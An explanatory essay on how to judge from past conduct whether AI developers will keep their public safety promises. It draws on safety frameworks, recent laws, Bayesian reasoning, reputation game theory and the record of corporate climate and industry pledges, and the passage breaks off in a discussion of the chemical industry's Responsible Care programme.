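# What past conduct is evidence that an AI developer will keep its safety promises

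## What AI developers have promised, and what counts as keeping it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, report what they find, guard the models against theft and, in some cases, stop work if the risks grow too high. A safety promise is a developer's public statement that it will or will not do something for the sake of safety.

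Many of these promises apply only to future situations. A company that pledges today to hold back a dangerous model gives up nothing until it has such a model, and by then a rival may be about to release one too. Before then, a regulator has to decide how closely to watch the company, an engineer whether to work there, a hospital whether to buy its product, and a pension fund whether to buy its shares. All of them can look at how the company has behaved so far, but first someone has to settle what it promised and what would count as keeping the promise, and the texts leave much room for argument.

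### From voluntary pledges to law

On July 21, 2023, President Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce voluntary commitments. The fact sheet in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), from AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies would red-team their models, which means attacking them to find flaws, and have outside experts do the same. They would share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. They would also research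 societal risks and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues.

The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Taken literally, this meant that a company behind the leaders could keep releasing models without those commitments applying to any of them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the point of comparison to the most advanced model of the company making the commitment. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies.

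The next round of promises was narrower and more demanding. On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates among them. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If nothing could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies could let their approaches "evolve" if they told the public and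 gave reasons, so a company that revises its approach openly has not broken the commitments. This allowance does not cover a silent revision, meaning a material change that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify.

Some companies already had frameworks by then. Anthropic (2023) published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

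Legislators then made safety frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must write, publish, and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework.

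New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 with nearly the same duties. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. It also requires large developers to file a statement with the state about who owns them and whom to contact. Both laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

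The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on the providers of the most advanced models. Providers can meet those duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, and those that don't sign it must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The relevant part of the Code, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is stricter than the American statutes about what goes into a framework. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would need. They may go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. They log how and why they change the framework, and at least once a year they review their own adherence to it, including any lapses and the reasons for them. The EU's AI Office gets the unredacted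 framework within five business days, but the public gets only summaries, "as necessary". The AI Office has had power to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Putting safety promises into law has not settled whether developers can be trusted to keep them, at least in the United States. California and New York specify the topics a framework must cover but leave the thresholds and safeguards to the developer. A company risks a fine if it breaks its framework, but it can avoid the fine by loosening the framework first, which requires little more than a public justification. The fine is also small, since a million dollars is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which SB 53 begins to apply.

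### How a framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and on what it will do if it finds them. It is built from if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability. For example, a developer might promise that if tests show a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, then before release it will have filters that block such requests and security good enough to keep criminals from stealing the weights. Many frameworks add a pause commitment. If a model reaches the capability before the safeguards are ready, the developer stops training or delays release until they are. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting in the policies it compared.

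Under this design, a company doesn't have to pay for protections its present models don't require, and outsiders know in advance what to expect. But the company usually runs the test that decides whether it must act on the promise. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company's policy used to require an "affirmative case", a document explaining how it had mitigated the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and called for more subjective judgement than it would like. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has also acknowledged that a developer has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed when crossing it triggers very costly safeguards or a pause.

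Frameworks may also contain an escape clause, which lets the developer lower its safeguards under stated conditions, usually that a rival has not matched them. Such clauses can widen over time. Anthropic's 2023 version applied in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless bad actor seemed about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, the clause applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the policy's commitments were therefore conditional in principle. A developer that invokes such a clause has kept its promise to the letter, but people who were counting on the safeguard still lose it. Anyone scoring a promise should record its escape clause on the day the developer makes the promise, since both critics and defenders will later remember the clause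 selectively.

### Kept, missed, withdrawn, untested

At any time, a promise is in one of four states. It is kept if the developer did what it promised when it was due, and missed if the developer did not. It is withdrawn if the developer removed or loosened it before it was due, and untested if it still stands and is not yet due. Tightening a promise does not count as withdrawing it.

Anthropic keeps a dated public log of its policy, lapses included, and so its record supplies convenient examples (which says nothing about how it ranks against developers that keep no such log). When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company committed to writing a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026: kept. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month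 interval in its policy had run out: missed, though by very little, and the company judged the risk minimal. The revised policy extended the interval to six months, so the same promise was missed for one round and loosened for the rounds to come. The affirmative case was untested for as long as Anthropic judged that no model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, a rewrite of the policy turned it into a recommendation for the whole industry, and it became withdrawn. (The same rewrite removed the company's pause commitment.)

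How a scorer treats withdrawn promises can greatly change the result. A hypothetical developer might have made ten promises, of which it kept four, missed one, and withdrew three before they came due, with two still untested.

| Promises in the count | Kept | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that came due | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Those that came due, plus those withdrawn | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| All ten | 4 of 10 | 40% |

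The 40 percent figure can be set aside because it counts promises that are not yet due as failures. That leaves 80 and 50 percent. The argument for 80 is that nobody knows whether the developer would have kept the three promises it withdrew. Its rate would have been 88 percent (7 of 8) if it had kept all three, and 50 percent if it had missed them all.

One objection to the 80 percent figure is that the developer can raise it at will by withdrawing promises it expects to break. If it had seen the one failure coming and withdrawn that promise a week before the deadline, its rate on promises that came due would have been 4 of 4, though no one would have been any safer. The rate that includes withdrawn promises would still have been 4 of 8.

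That second rate is also flawed, because it penalises a company for dropping a pledge that had become pointless or replacing one with a better pledge. Williams and Freund argue that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow in practice. They may well be right, but anyone who relied on the old commitment still goes without the safeguard. The 50 percent figure is therefore more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a promise now. The 80 percent figure measures how often the company does what it said once a deadline arrives. A fair scorer publishes all four counts so that readers can work out the rate they need.

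### What belongs in the count at all

All of this assumes a list of ten promises. Drawing up that list also takes judgement, because companies make statements of very different strength and don't always label them well.

A commitment binds the developer to something definite, such as Anthropic's current undertaking to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. A stated intention is weaker because it describes what the developer plans to do but leaves room to change the plan. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic published an account of the safeguards it was preparing for more dangerous models and called the descriptions "non-binding". An aspirational goal is a target that the developer may miss without breaking its word. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap consists of such goals, which the company describes as "ambitious but achievable" and not as hard commitments,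 though it concedes that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

An aspiration can be labeled a commitment, or the reverse. For example, the eighth White House "commitment", to help address society's greatest challenges, is an aspiration.

Outsiders also form impressions of what a developer has promised from employees' remarks, interviews and one-line summaries, without any text that fully supports them. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding, although the escape clause was in a footnote, and that the company failed to correct readers who believed this. They also report a dispute over how strong the commitment ever was.

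These differences affect which developers look good. If a scorer counts goals as promises, a developer that publishes twenty hard targets and reaches twelve will look worse than one that publishes nothing, and other developers will learn to publish nothing. Counting impressions as promises means scoring a company on what other people believed. But if the scorer ignores impressions, a company can gain trust by appearing to make a strong promise while being held only to the weaker one in a footnote. It is sensible to classify each statement by its wording on the day it was made, and to record misleading impressions separately as evidence about candour. The distinction may also come to matter in court, because a company can violate its framework only where the framework binds it to something.

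Even a clear commitment can be hard to score from outside. Wang and colleagues found that the White House text contained no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, they turned the pledge on societal risks into four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company got a point if the researchers found that its own public documentation showed compliance, and a zero otherwise. But only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything of the kind. A company that scored zero on a question may therefore still have complied, and the average score of 53 percent reflects only the compliance that the researchers could find in public documents.

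The most direct evidence from a developer's past conduct is whether it has followed its published plans and how it has revised them. Three other kinds of conduct may help show whether it will keep its word: restraint, such as holding back a model or refusing a contract; disclosing incidents and giving outside checkers access; and advocating for or against rules that would bind the developer itself.

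## When past conduct tells reliable developers from unreliable ones

Suppose there are only two kinds of AI developer: reliable ones, which will keep their safety promises when doing so becomes expensive, and unreliable ones, which will not. Many real companies would keep some promises and break others, but two types are enough to work out how much a piece of conduct should change an outsider's mind. That depends on how differently the two types would have behaved. If both would have published a report on their latest model, the report may be worth reading, but publishing it does not help anyone tell them apart.

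### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio of a piece of conduct is how much more probable it is from a reliable developer than from an unreliable one. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the odds after seeing the conduct (the posterior odds) equal the odds before (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio. With R for "reliable", U for "unreliable" and C for the conduct:

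P(R | C) / P(U | C) = P(R) / P(U) × P(C | R) / P(C | U)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer is reliable. The developer promises to publish a report on its next model, which requires little sacrifice, and does so. A reliable developer would have kept that promise with probability 0.95, and an unreliable one with probability 0.90, since it had hardly any reason to break it. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06, so the outsider's estimate rises from 50 percent to 51. Ten such promises, all kept, would raise it from 50 percent to about 63, or odds of 1.72 to 1.

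Suppose the developer instead delays a profitable release by several months to finish its safeguards. If a reliable developer would do that with probability 0.6 and an unreliable one with probability 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 6, and this one act raises the outsider's confidence that the developer is reliable to about 86 percent. It would take about 33 of the easy promises to have the same effect.

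| Conduct | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the developer is reliable, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One cheap promise kept | 1.06 | 51% |
| Ten cheap promises kept | 1.72 | 63% |
| Nine cheap promises kept, one missed | 0.81 | 45% |
| Costly act taken | 6 | 86% |
| Costly act declined | 0.44 | 31% |

Missing an easy promise is much stronger evidence about a developer than keeping one. An unreliable developer is twice as likely as a reliable one to miss such a promise (a probability of 0.10 against 0.05), so a single miss halves the odds that the developer is reliable and cancels the evidence from about thirteen kept promises.

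Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, does the same calculation for a seller whose products have sometimes worked and sometimes failed. As the number of sales grows, buyers' beliefs converge on the truth about the seller, provided each sale is a separate test. A long list of kept promises would be informative in the same way only if each promise was also a separate test.

The 63 percent figure also assumes that the ten promises are independent, meaning that for a developer of a given type, keeping one promise doesn't make keeping the next more likely. If one team writes all ten reports from one template, and the only real decision was whether to fund the team, the reports count as one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, and the outsider's estimate should be 51 percent. Most real records probably lie between these cases, so it is safer to count a developer's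 decisions than its documents.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI developers, and the numbers above are invented. The calculation is still useful because, to do it, people have to state what they think an unreliable developer would have done, which is easy to overlook when a company has just done something admirable.

### Why a good record might continue

A company may have kept its promises because the people who run it care about safety, because breaking them would have harmed the company, or because it has become good at the work they require. All three are reasons to expect it to keep future promises, but they differ in how reliable they remain when circumstances change.

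Cabral separates "trust", where buyers expect a seller to do something because cheating would cost it future business, from "reputation", where they believe the seller is of a certain type. Scholars of environmental law draw a similar distinction. In *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, Zaelke and Higdon (2021) name two main theories of why people comply: the logic of consequences, in which people weigh what they stand to gain and lose, and the logic of appropriateness, in which they do what they think someone in their position ought to do.

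Compliance that rests on incentives lasts only as long as the incentives do. In Cabral's simplest model, a seller charges 1 in every period for a product that costs e to make properly. Buyers discover the quality only after paying, and once cheated they never buy again. A seller who cheats gets 1 now and nothing later, while an honest seller gets 1 − e in every period. Honesty is more profitable if δ, the value today of a dollar due next period, is greater than e. With δ at 0.8 and e at 0.6, the seller stays honest indefinitely. If e then rises permanently to 0.9, the seller cheats at once. Buyers could not have predicted this from the seller's record, because only the cost has changed.

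In a version about lending, Cabral lets the borrower's profits vary from year to year. The hard case is a bad year, when a borrower who would repay in an average year does better by keeping the money. For an AI developer, a bad year might be one in which safeguards have become expensive and a rival is about to release a better model. Besides losing customers, a developer that breaks a promise may leave its employees aggrieved and damage morale, as Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) note. This harm may remain even if customers don't care.

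Outsiders care about the values of a company's leaders because values can last when incentives change. Leaders who kept a promise because they thought it was right have some reason to keep the next one, even when they have more to lose by keeping it. But they may never have faced a strong temptation to break a promise, and they can change their minds or leave.

Developers build the capacity to keep safety promises through practice. A company that has tested every model for dangerous abilities has staff who know how to run the tests, working tools, and time for testing in its release schedule. It still has all of these when a rival pulls ahead, which makes the promise easier to keep, though it doesn't make anyone want to keep it. The capacity also may not transfer to other safety work. A team that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge does not learn from that work how to keep a foreign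 intelligence service from stealing the weights.

Outsiders can't tell from a kept promise alone which of these led the company to keep it. The best clue is a promise the company kept even though its incentives favored breaking it. Such cases are rarer than they seem, because even an unreliable company has an incentive to keep its word if it plans ahead.

### How an unreliable developer can build a good record

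Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show reliability in this setting, so the other person benefits from building a reputation by behaving reliably, and may later benefit from exploiting it. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), describing Sobel's argument in *Reputation Pays*, write that an enemy therefore has a reason to behave like a friend for a while. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise the usual course of events as a period of trust-building, then exploitation, and no trust after that.

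The condition behind this is short. An unreliable party keeps a promise as long as

G < δV

where G is what it would gain by breaking the promise now, V is what it can expect later from still being trusted, and δ again discounts the future. V includes whatever it will gain by breaking a bigger promise one day. So a larger prize for betrayal later on makes an unreliable party behave better now.

In an example from Salonen and Wiberg, a board must fill a post for each of five terms. One candidate is dull and will be worth 0.5 to the board every term. The other will be worth 1 in any term he acts loyally and 0 in any term he doesn't, and the board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he is the loyal sort. For a single term, the board would choose the dull candidate. Over five terms, it does better to hire the other, because even a disloyal candidate has reason to act loyally.

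A disloyal office-holder gets a payoff of 3 for a term in which he cheats by following his own policy, 2 for a term in which he does what the board wants, and 1 for a term out of office. If he cheats in the first of the five terms, the board never hires him again, and his total is 3 plus 1 for each of the other four terms, or 7. If he waits, he can expect a total of 10. So he does what the board wants for three terms, is equally likely to comply or cheat in the fourth, and cheats in the fifth if he is still in office.

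After three loyal terms the board has learned nothing about whether he is loyal. Both sorts of man were certain to act loyally in those terms, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the probability that he is loyal is still one in three. A loyal fourth term would be the first evidence of his loyalty, and it would raise that probability to one in two. Meanwhile, the board has had several terms of good service from a man who may be planning to betray it, and Salonen and Wiberg think it should be pleased with that. Likewise, if an AI developer publishes honest test results only because it wants to be trusted later, the public still gets the results.

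This example closely resembles a model in Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), in which a monopolist faces a series of would-be rivals. Each time a rival enters the market, the monopolist can start a price war or give in. A "strong" monopolist likes price wars. A "weak" one loses 1 in each, but gains more than 1 whenever a rival stays away. If everyone knows that the monopolist is weak, threats are useless. It will not fight the last rival, because there are no later rivals to deter. The second-last rival can see that, so it enters too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier rival.

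Kreps and Wilson found that a little doubt changes this completely. In their main numerical case, rivals initially see a one in ten chance that the monopolist is strong. A rival who enters gains 0.5 if the monopolist gives in and loses 0.5 if it fights. A weak monopolist will then fight any rival who enters while five or more remain, just as a strong one would. It fights with probability 7/9 when four remain and 1/3 when three remain. When two remain, the probability is again 1/3 if it has fought up to then, and it never fights the last rival.

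A strong monopolist always fights, so these figures give the likelihood ratio of a fight at each point. The ratio is 1 while five or more rivals remain, so an observer could watch a hundred early fights and learn nothing about whether the monopolist is strong. It rises to about 1.3 with four rivals left and 3 with three or two left, and a fight against the last rival would prove that the monopolist is strong. Even if rivals see only one chance in a thousand that the monopolist is strong, they stay out as long as more than ten of them remain.

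An important exception arises when the weak monopolist is impatient. Let a be its gain each time a rival stays away. If its discount factor is below 1/(a + 1), it gives in to the first rival who enters, because even if one fight kept every later rival out, the gain would be worth less today than the 1 it would lose by fighting. If a is 2, the threshold is one third. Below the threshold, only a strong monopolist fights, so the first fight identifies it with certainty.

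Keeping small promises therefore separates reliable developers from careless or short-sighted ones. It does much less to separate them from unreliable developers who are patient, and AI developers have good reasons to be patient. Governments that trust them may regulate them lightly, customers may sign long contracts, and engineers who care about safety may come to work for them. A developer that breaks its promises while they are still easy to keep risks losing nearly all of these benefits. In the worked example, the probability of 0.90 for an unreliable developer was, if anything, too low. For a patient one, it might be as high as for a reliable developer.

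In the Kreps and Wilson model, giving in once proves weakness, but a real developer can miss a small promise by accident. Cabral shows that when even honest sellers' products sometimes fail, buyers do better to stop buying for a limited time than to leave forever after one failure. Anthropic's round of evaluations that ran three days late seems to warrant similar leniency.

Good conduct can reveal more when the stakes rise gradually. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models a decision-maker who may be secretly biased and an adviser who would prefer to be candid with her. If the possible bias is large and her initial reputation is poor, the best arrangement starts with unimportant decisions and moves up to important ones. The biased decision-maker is then always indifferent between behaving well and showing her bias, and she sometimes shows it, so her reputation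 improves a little each time she behaves well. If far more were at stake later, she would never show her bias early on, and her good behaviour would reveal nothing. By the same reasoning, outsiders could learn more from a developer whose promises gradually become harder to keep than from one that goes straight from publishing reports to deciding whether to shelve its best model.

Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any result out of a game like theirs by choosing the initial uncertainty cleverly. They showed that patient imitation can be rational, but not that any AI developer is doing it, and many companies struggle to plan even two years ahead. The models are a reason to give a developer little credit for keeping small promises, but not to suspect it for keeping them, since a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

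### Signals that cost something

If conduct that any developer can easily imitate is uninformative, the obvious thing to look for is conduct that an unreliable developer would lose too much by imitating. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls such conduct "costly signals" and applies the idea to AI. It sorts the signals into four kinds, which differ in when the sender bears the loss and in whether its later conduct changes the size of that loss. One case study, on companies that build language models, includes Anthropic's decision to delay the release of the first Claude.

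| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | None | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | It can earn some of the cost back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

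A large sacrifice is not enough to show that a developer is reliable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk costs work badly for this, because an aggressive state would give up at least as much as a restrained one to look harmless. Both would gain from being left alone to build their AI, but the aggressive state would also gain the chance to dominate others afterwards.

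The argument carries over to companies. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to a reliable developer. To an unreliable one it is worth 15, since it collects the same 10 and then another 5 by breaking its promise. Any entry fee that the reliable developer would pay, the unreliable one would pay too. A testing laboratory that costs 8 is a real expense and may do a lot of good, but as a signal it fails. Installment costs have the same weakness. (In practice a company can usually stop paying them, and outsiders may then notice that it has.)

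A sunk cost can still be evidence of reliability if the purchase is worth less to an unreliable developer. A company that means to ignore its test results has less use for a laboratory, and a company short of cash may be unable to wait for the reward. The worked example made a similar assumption when it gave an unreliable developer a 0.1 probability of delaying its release. If that probability were 0.5, perhaps because the developer badly wanted a government's goodwill, the likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 1.2, and the outsider's confidence that the developer is reliable would end at 55 percent instead of 86.

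Tying hands is more promising because the penalty falls only on a developer that breaks its word. If a developer would gain 5 by breaking its promise but face a penalty of 6, it will keep the promise even if it is unreliable. The penalty changes the developer's incentives without revealing its values, but that may not matter to someone who only wants the promise kept.

Patell and Guest raise two difficulties here that get worse as AI becomes more powerful. In the first, which they call the power shift problem, a penalty that looks large today may be trivial beside what the sender could gain later, and the sender may by then be too powerful for the intended enforcer to punish. For example, a penalty of 6 is enough to deter a sender who would gain 5 by breaking the promise, but it no longer works if that gain rises to 50. The second is the type shift problem. Models of signalling usually assume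 that the sender's character is fixed, but governments change hands and people change their aims, perhaps most of all when great power comes within reach, so even a sincere signal can turn out to be misleading.

Reducible costs deal with part of this. A state could place assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its commitment. This would give it a material reason to comply even if voters and allies weren't angry enough to punish a violation. The deposit would have to exceed the gain from cheating, and such arrangements are largely untried. Patell and Guest also discuss what they call foreclosure guarantees, which are steps that would make the forbidden act difficult or impossible. These would be the most reassuring if other countries could check them, but at present they mostly can't.

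These difficulties are most severe for a state about to gain overwhelming superiority. A company is subject to courts and a government and will probably still need customers, so penalties should remain more effective against it. Patell and Guest expect reassurance to be easier when observers are unsure of a state's intentions than when they are certain it is hostile. Several partial signals together might then be enough. An outsider who starts out thinking a developer is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable is similarly unsure, and so should be easier to reassure.

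### Promises that ask little

A developer can also get a good record by promising only what it was going to do anyway. The classic discussion of this selection effect is about treaties. By the mid-1990s, a group of political scientists and lawyers had found that states generally comply with the treaties they sign, despite little enforcement. This group, which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) call the managerial school in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, concluded that enforcement matters little and that lapses are best handled through consultation, technical and financial help, and openness. Downs and colleagues agreed that states generally comply but rejected most of what the school concluded from this.

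In their example, a school-board member wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done any harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now have 75 percent fewer rehearsals, and to fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make very few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her own district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, and she can learn very little from the number of mistakes until she knows how hard the music was.

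For treaties, the equivalent of difficult music is what Downs and colleagues call depth, or how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries each impose a tariff of 100 percent. Each would like to keep its own tariff while the other cuts, and each can punish cheating by putting its tariff back up. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to protect an agreement to cut tariffs by 5 percent. No threat, even of permanent retaliation, can protect a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Countries that can't punish each other much will therefore sign shallow treaties and comply with them.

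Several famous treaties fit this pattern. SALT II, the second strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Countries made most of their cuts in emissions of the ozone-depleting gases covered by the Montreal Protocol before they ratified it. In world trade and European integration, enforcement grew stronger as commitments deepened. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was exceptionally ambitious, and its signatories broke it repeatedly. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons despite a limit of 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced.

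Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two leading members of the managerial school, held that states seldom break treaties on purpose. More often the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to comply, or conditions have changed beyond its control. They also thought that openness could deter violations without sanctions, since a state that expects to be found out expects to gain less from a violation. Some deep treaties did work without enforcement provisions, which supports their view. Downs and colleagues concede that the agreements on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms required large reductions, including a 40 percent cut in strategic warheads. But they doubt that these treaties were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was disappearing.

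They may be right about that, but their position has a weakness. Nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty, so a determined sceptic can always say that it would have complied anyway. Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates of depth are crude. Their argument shows that a high rate of compliance doesn't prove that treaties change behaviour, but it doesn't show that treaties have no effect. The same doubt applies to company pledges in other industries.

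The same promise can require much more change from one AI developer than from another. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. A signatory that had already published one had little left to do, while a signatory without one had to write it, choose thresholds and persuade its own engineers to accept them. A scorer who gives both companies one point for keeping the promise misses this difference. It would be better to record what each company was already doing when it signed and what the promise added.

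A second kind of selection comes from who makes promises. If safety-minded companies are more willing to make demanding promises, they will behave better than other companies even if the promises change nothing. This is a serious problem for studying whether promises work, but it helps in predicting what a company will do, because its willingness to make a demanding promise is then evidence about its character. That evidence is weaker if the company can withdraw the promise with little consequence before it comes due.

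The tariff model also implies that the punishment needed to sustain an agreement rises with how much the agreement requires. A company that kept a dozen shallow promises, with almost no penalty for breaking them, did roughly what one would expect of any company. By keeping a commitment to pause, the same company could lose months of revenue and its place among the leaders. If the penalty for breaking that commitment is a million-dollar fine, the twelve kept promises are weak evidence that the company would pause.

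## What became of safety and social pledges in other industries

AI developers have seldom had to give up much to keep a safety promise, so their records can't yet show how often they would. Companies in other industries have made public pledges about pollution, working conditions and the climate for decades, and researchers have studied what became of them.

### Emissions targets that fell due in 2020

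Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) give the clearest count in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*. They traced 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020 and had reported the target to CDP, which collects climate data from companies. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's emissions, either from its own operations or from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24 percent.

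By 2021, 633 of the companies had met their targets and 88 had failed. The other 320 had stopped reporting on the target without having reached it. They were still answering CDP's survey, since Jiang and colleagues left out companies that had stopped. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) describes an example, Finland's national airline, Finnair. By 2020, the airline's financial statements no longer mentioned its target for that year, and it had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

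The 320 look most like withdrawn promises, though some companies may have missed the target and not said so. The compliance rate depends heavily on how the scorer counts the 320, as it did for the hypothetical developer with ten promises.

| How the targets are counted | Met | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only those followed to a result | 633 of 721 | 88% |
| All, with dropped targets as not met | 633 of 1,041 | 61% |
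| All, with an estimate for dropped targets | about 751 of 1,041 | 72% |

Many of the 320 companies still reported their emissions after dropping their targets. Where the target was for a fixed amount of emissions, Jiang and colleagues could therefore check the outcome, and they found that 63 percent of those companies would have missed it. The last row of the table applies that share to all 320, which is a rough guess. Only 12 percent of the targets that companies followed to a result failed, so dropped targets were about five times as likely to be ones the company would have missed. Still, more than a third of the companies that dropped a target would have met it, and some had replaced it with a more ambitious one. Withdrawing a promise is therefore a bad sign, but it is weaker evidence than missing one.

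Hardly anyone noticed the failures. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The news covered three of the failures and none of the 320 disappearances. The researchers found no significant reaction in share prices, press sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. By contrast, the companies' environmental ratings and press sentiment had improved when they first announced the targets.

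FedEx and Kraft Heinz were exceptions. Their missed targets made news headlines, their shares fell by about 4 and 6 percent relative to what the market would have predicted, and both received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases are weak evidence, but both companies had admitted the failure in their own reports, which is apparently how the press found out. The few companies that faced consequences were therefore among those that had disclosed their failures.

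The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group of companies without targets, so it can't show that the targets reduced emissions. The results are also self-reported, and the companies that set targets were larger and had better environmental records than others reporting to CDP.

Longer-term climate pledges seem to have held up better so far. According to Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025), rollbacks of net-zero targets remain the exception. But most of those targets aren't due for decades, so companies have had little reason to withdraw them yet.

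### Companies that pledged and companies that did not

A company may meet a target that it would have met anyway, an objection Downs and colleagues raised about treaties. For example, The Japan Times (2024) reported that European banks with a net-zero pledge had cut lending to the sectors named in their climate goals, such as oil and gas, by 20 percent since 2018, but that banks without the pledge had cut such lending by just as much.

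Banks that join the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021, promise to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set targets for 2030 or sooner. Of the 331 banking groups in the euro area's register of company loans, 34 had joined, according to *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024). The paper measured how each member's lending to its targeted sectors changed after it joined, relative to its other lending, and compared this with lending by banks that never joined. It found no effect of joining, and the 95 percent confidence interval rules out a cut of more than 2.6 percent. Members also did not increase their financing of renewable power faster than other banks, and companies that borrowed from them were no more likely to set climate targets or reduce their verified emissions.

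The banks have not necessarily broken their promises, since their 2030 targets are still untested. The researchers could observe banks for at most about three years after they joined, and a bank might plan to make its cuts late. But a bank moving steadily towards its target should have begun to differ from its rivals by then, and an estimate this precise would probably have detected the difference.

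A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14 percent of Americans viewed the chemical industry favourably. In 1989 the industry's American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care, with six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt the codes, which specified what companies should do but let each company choose how far to reduce its pollution. Members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

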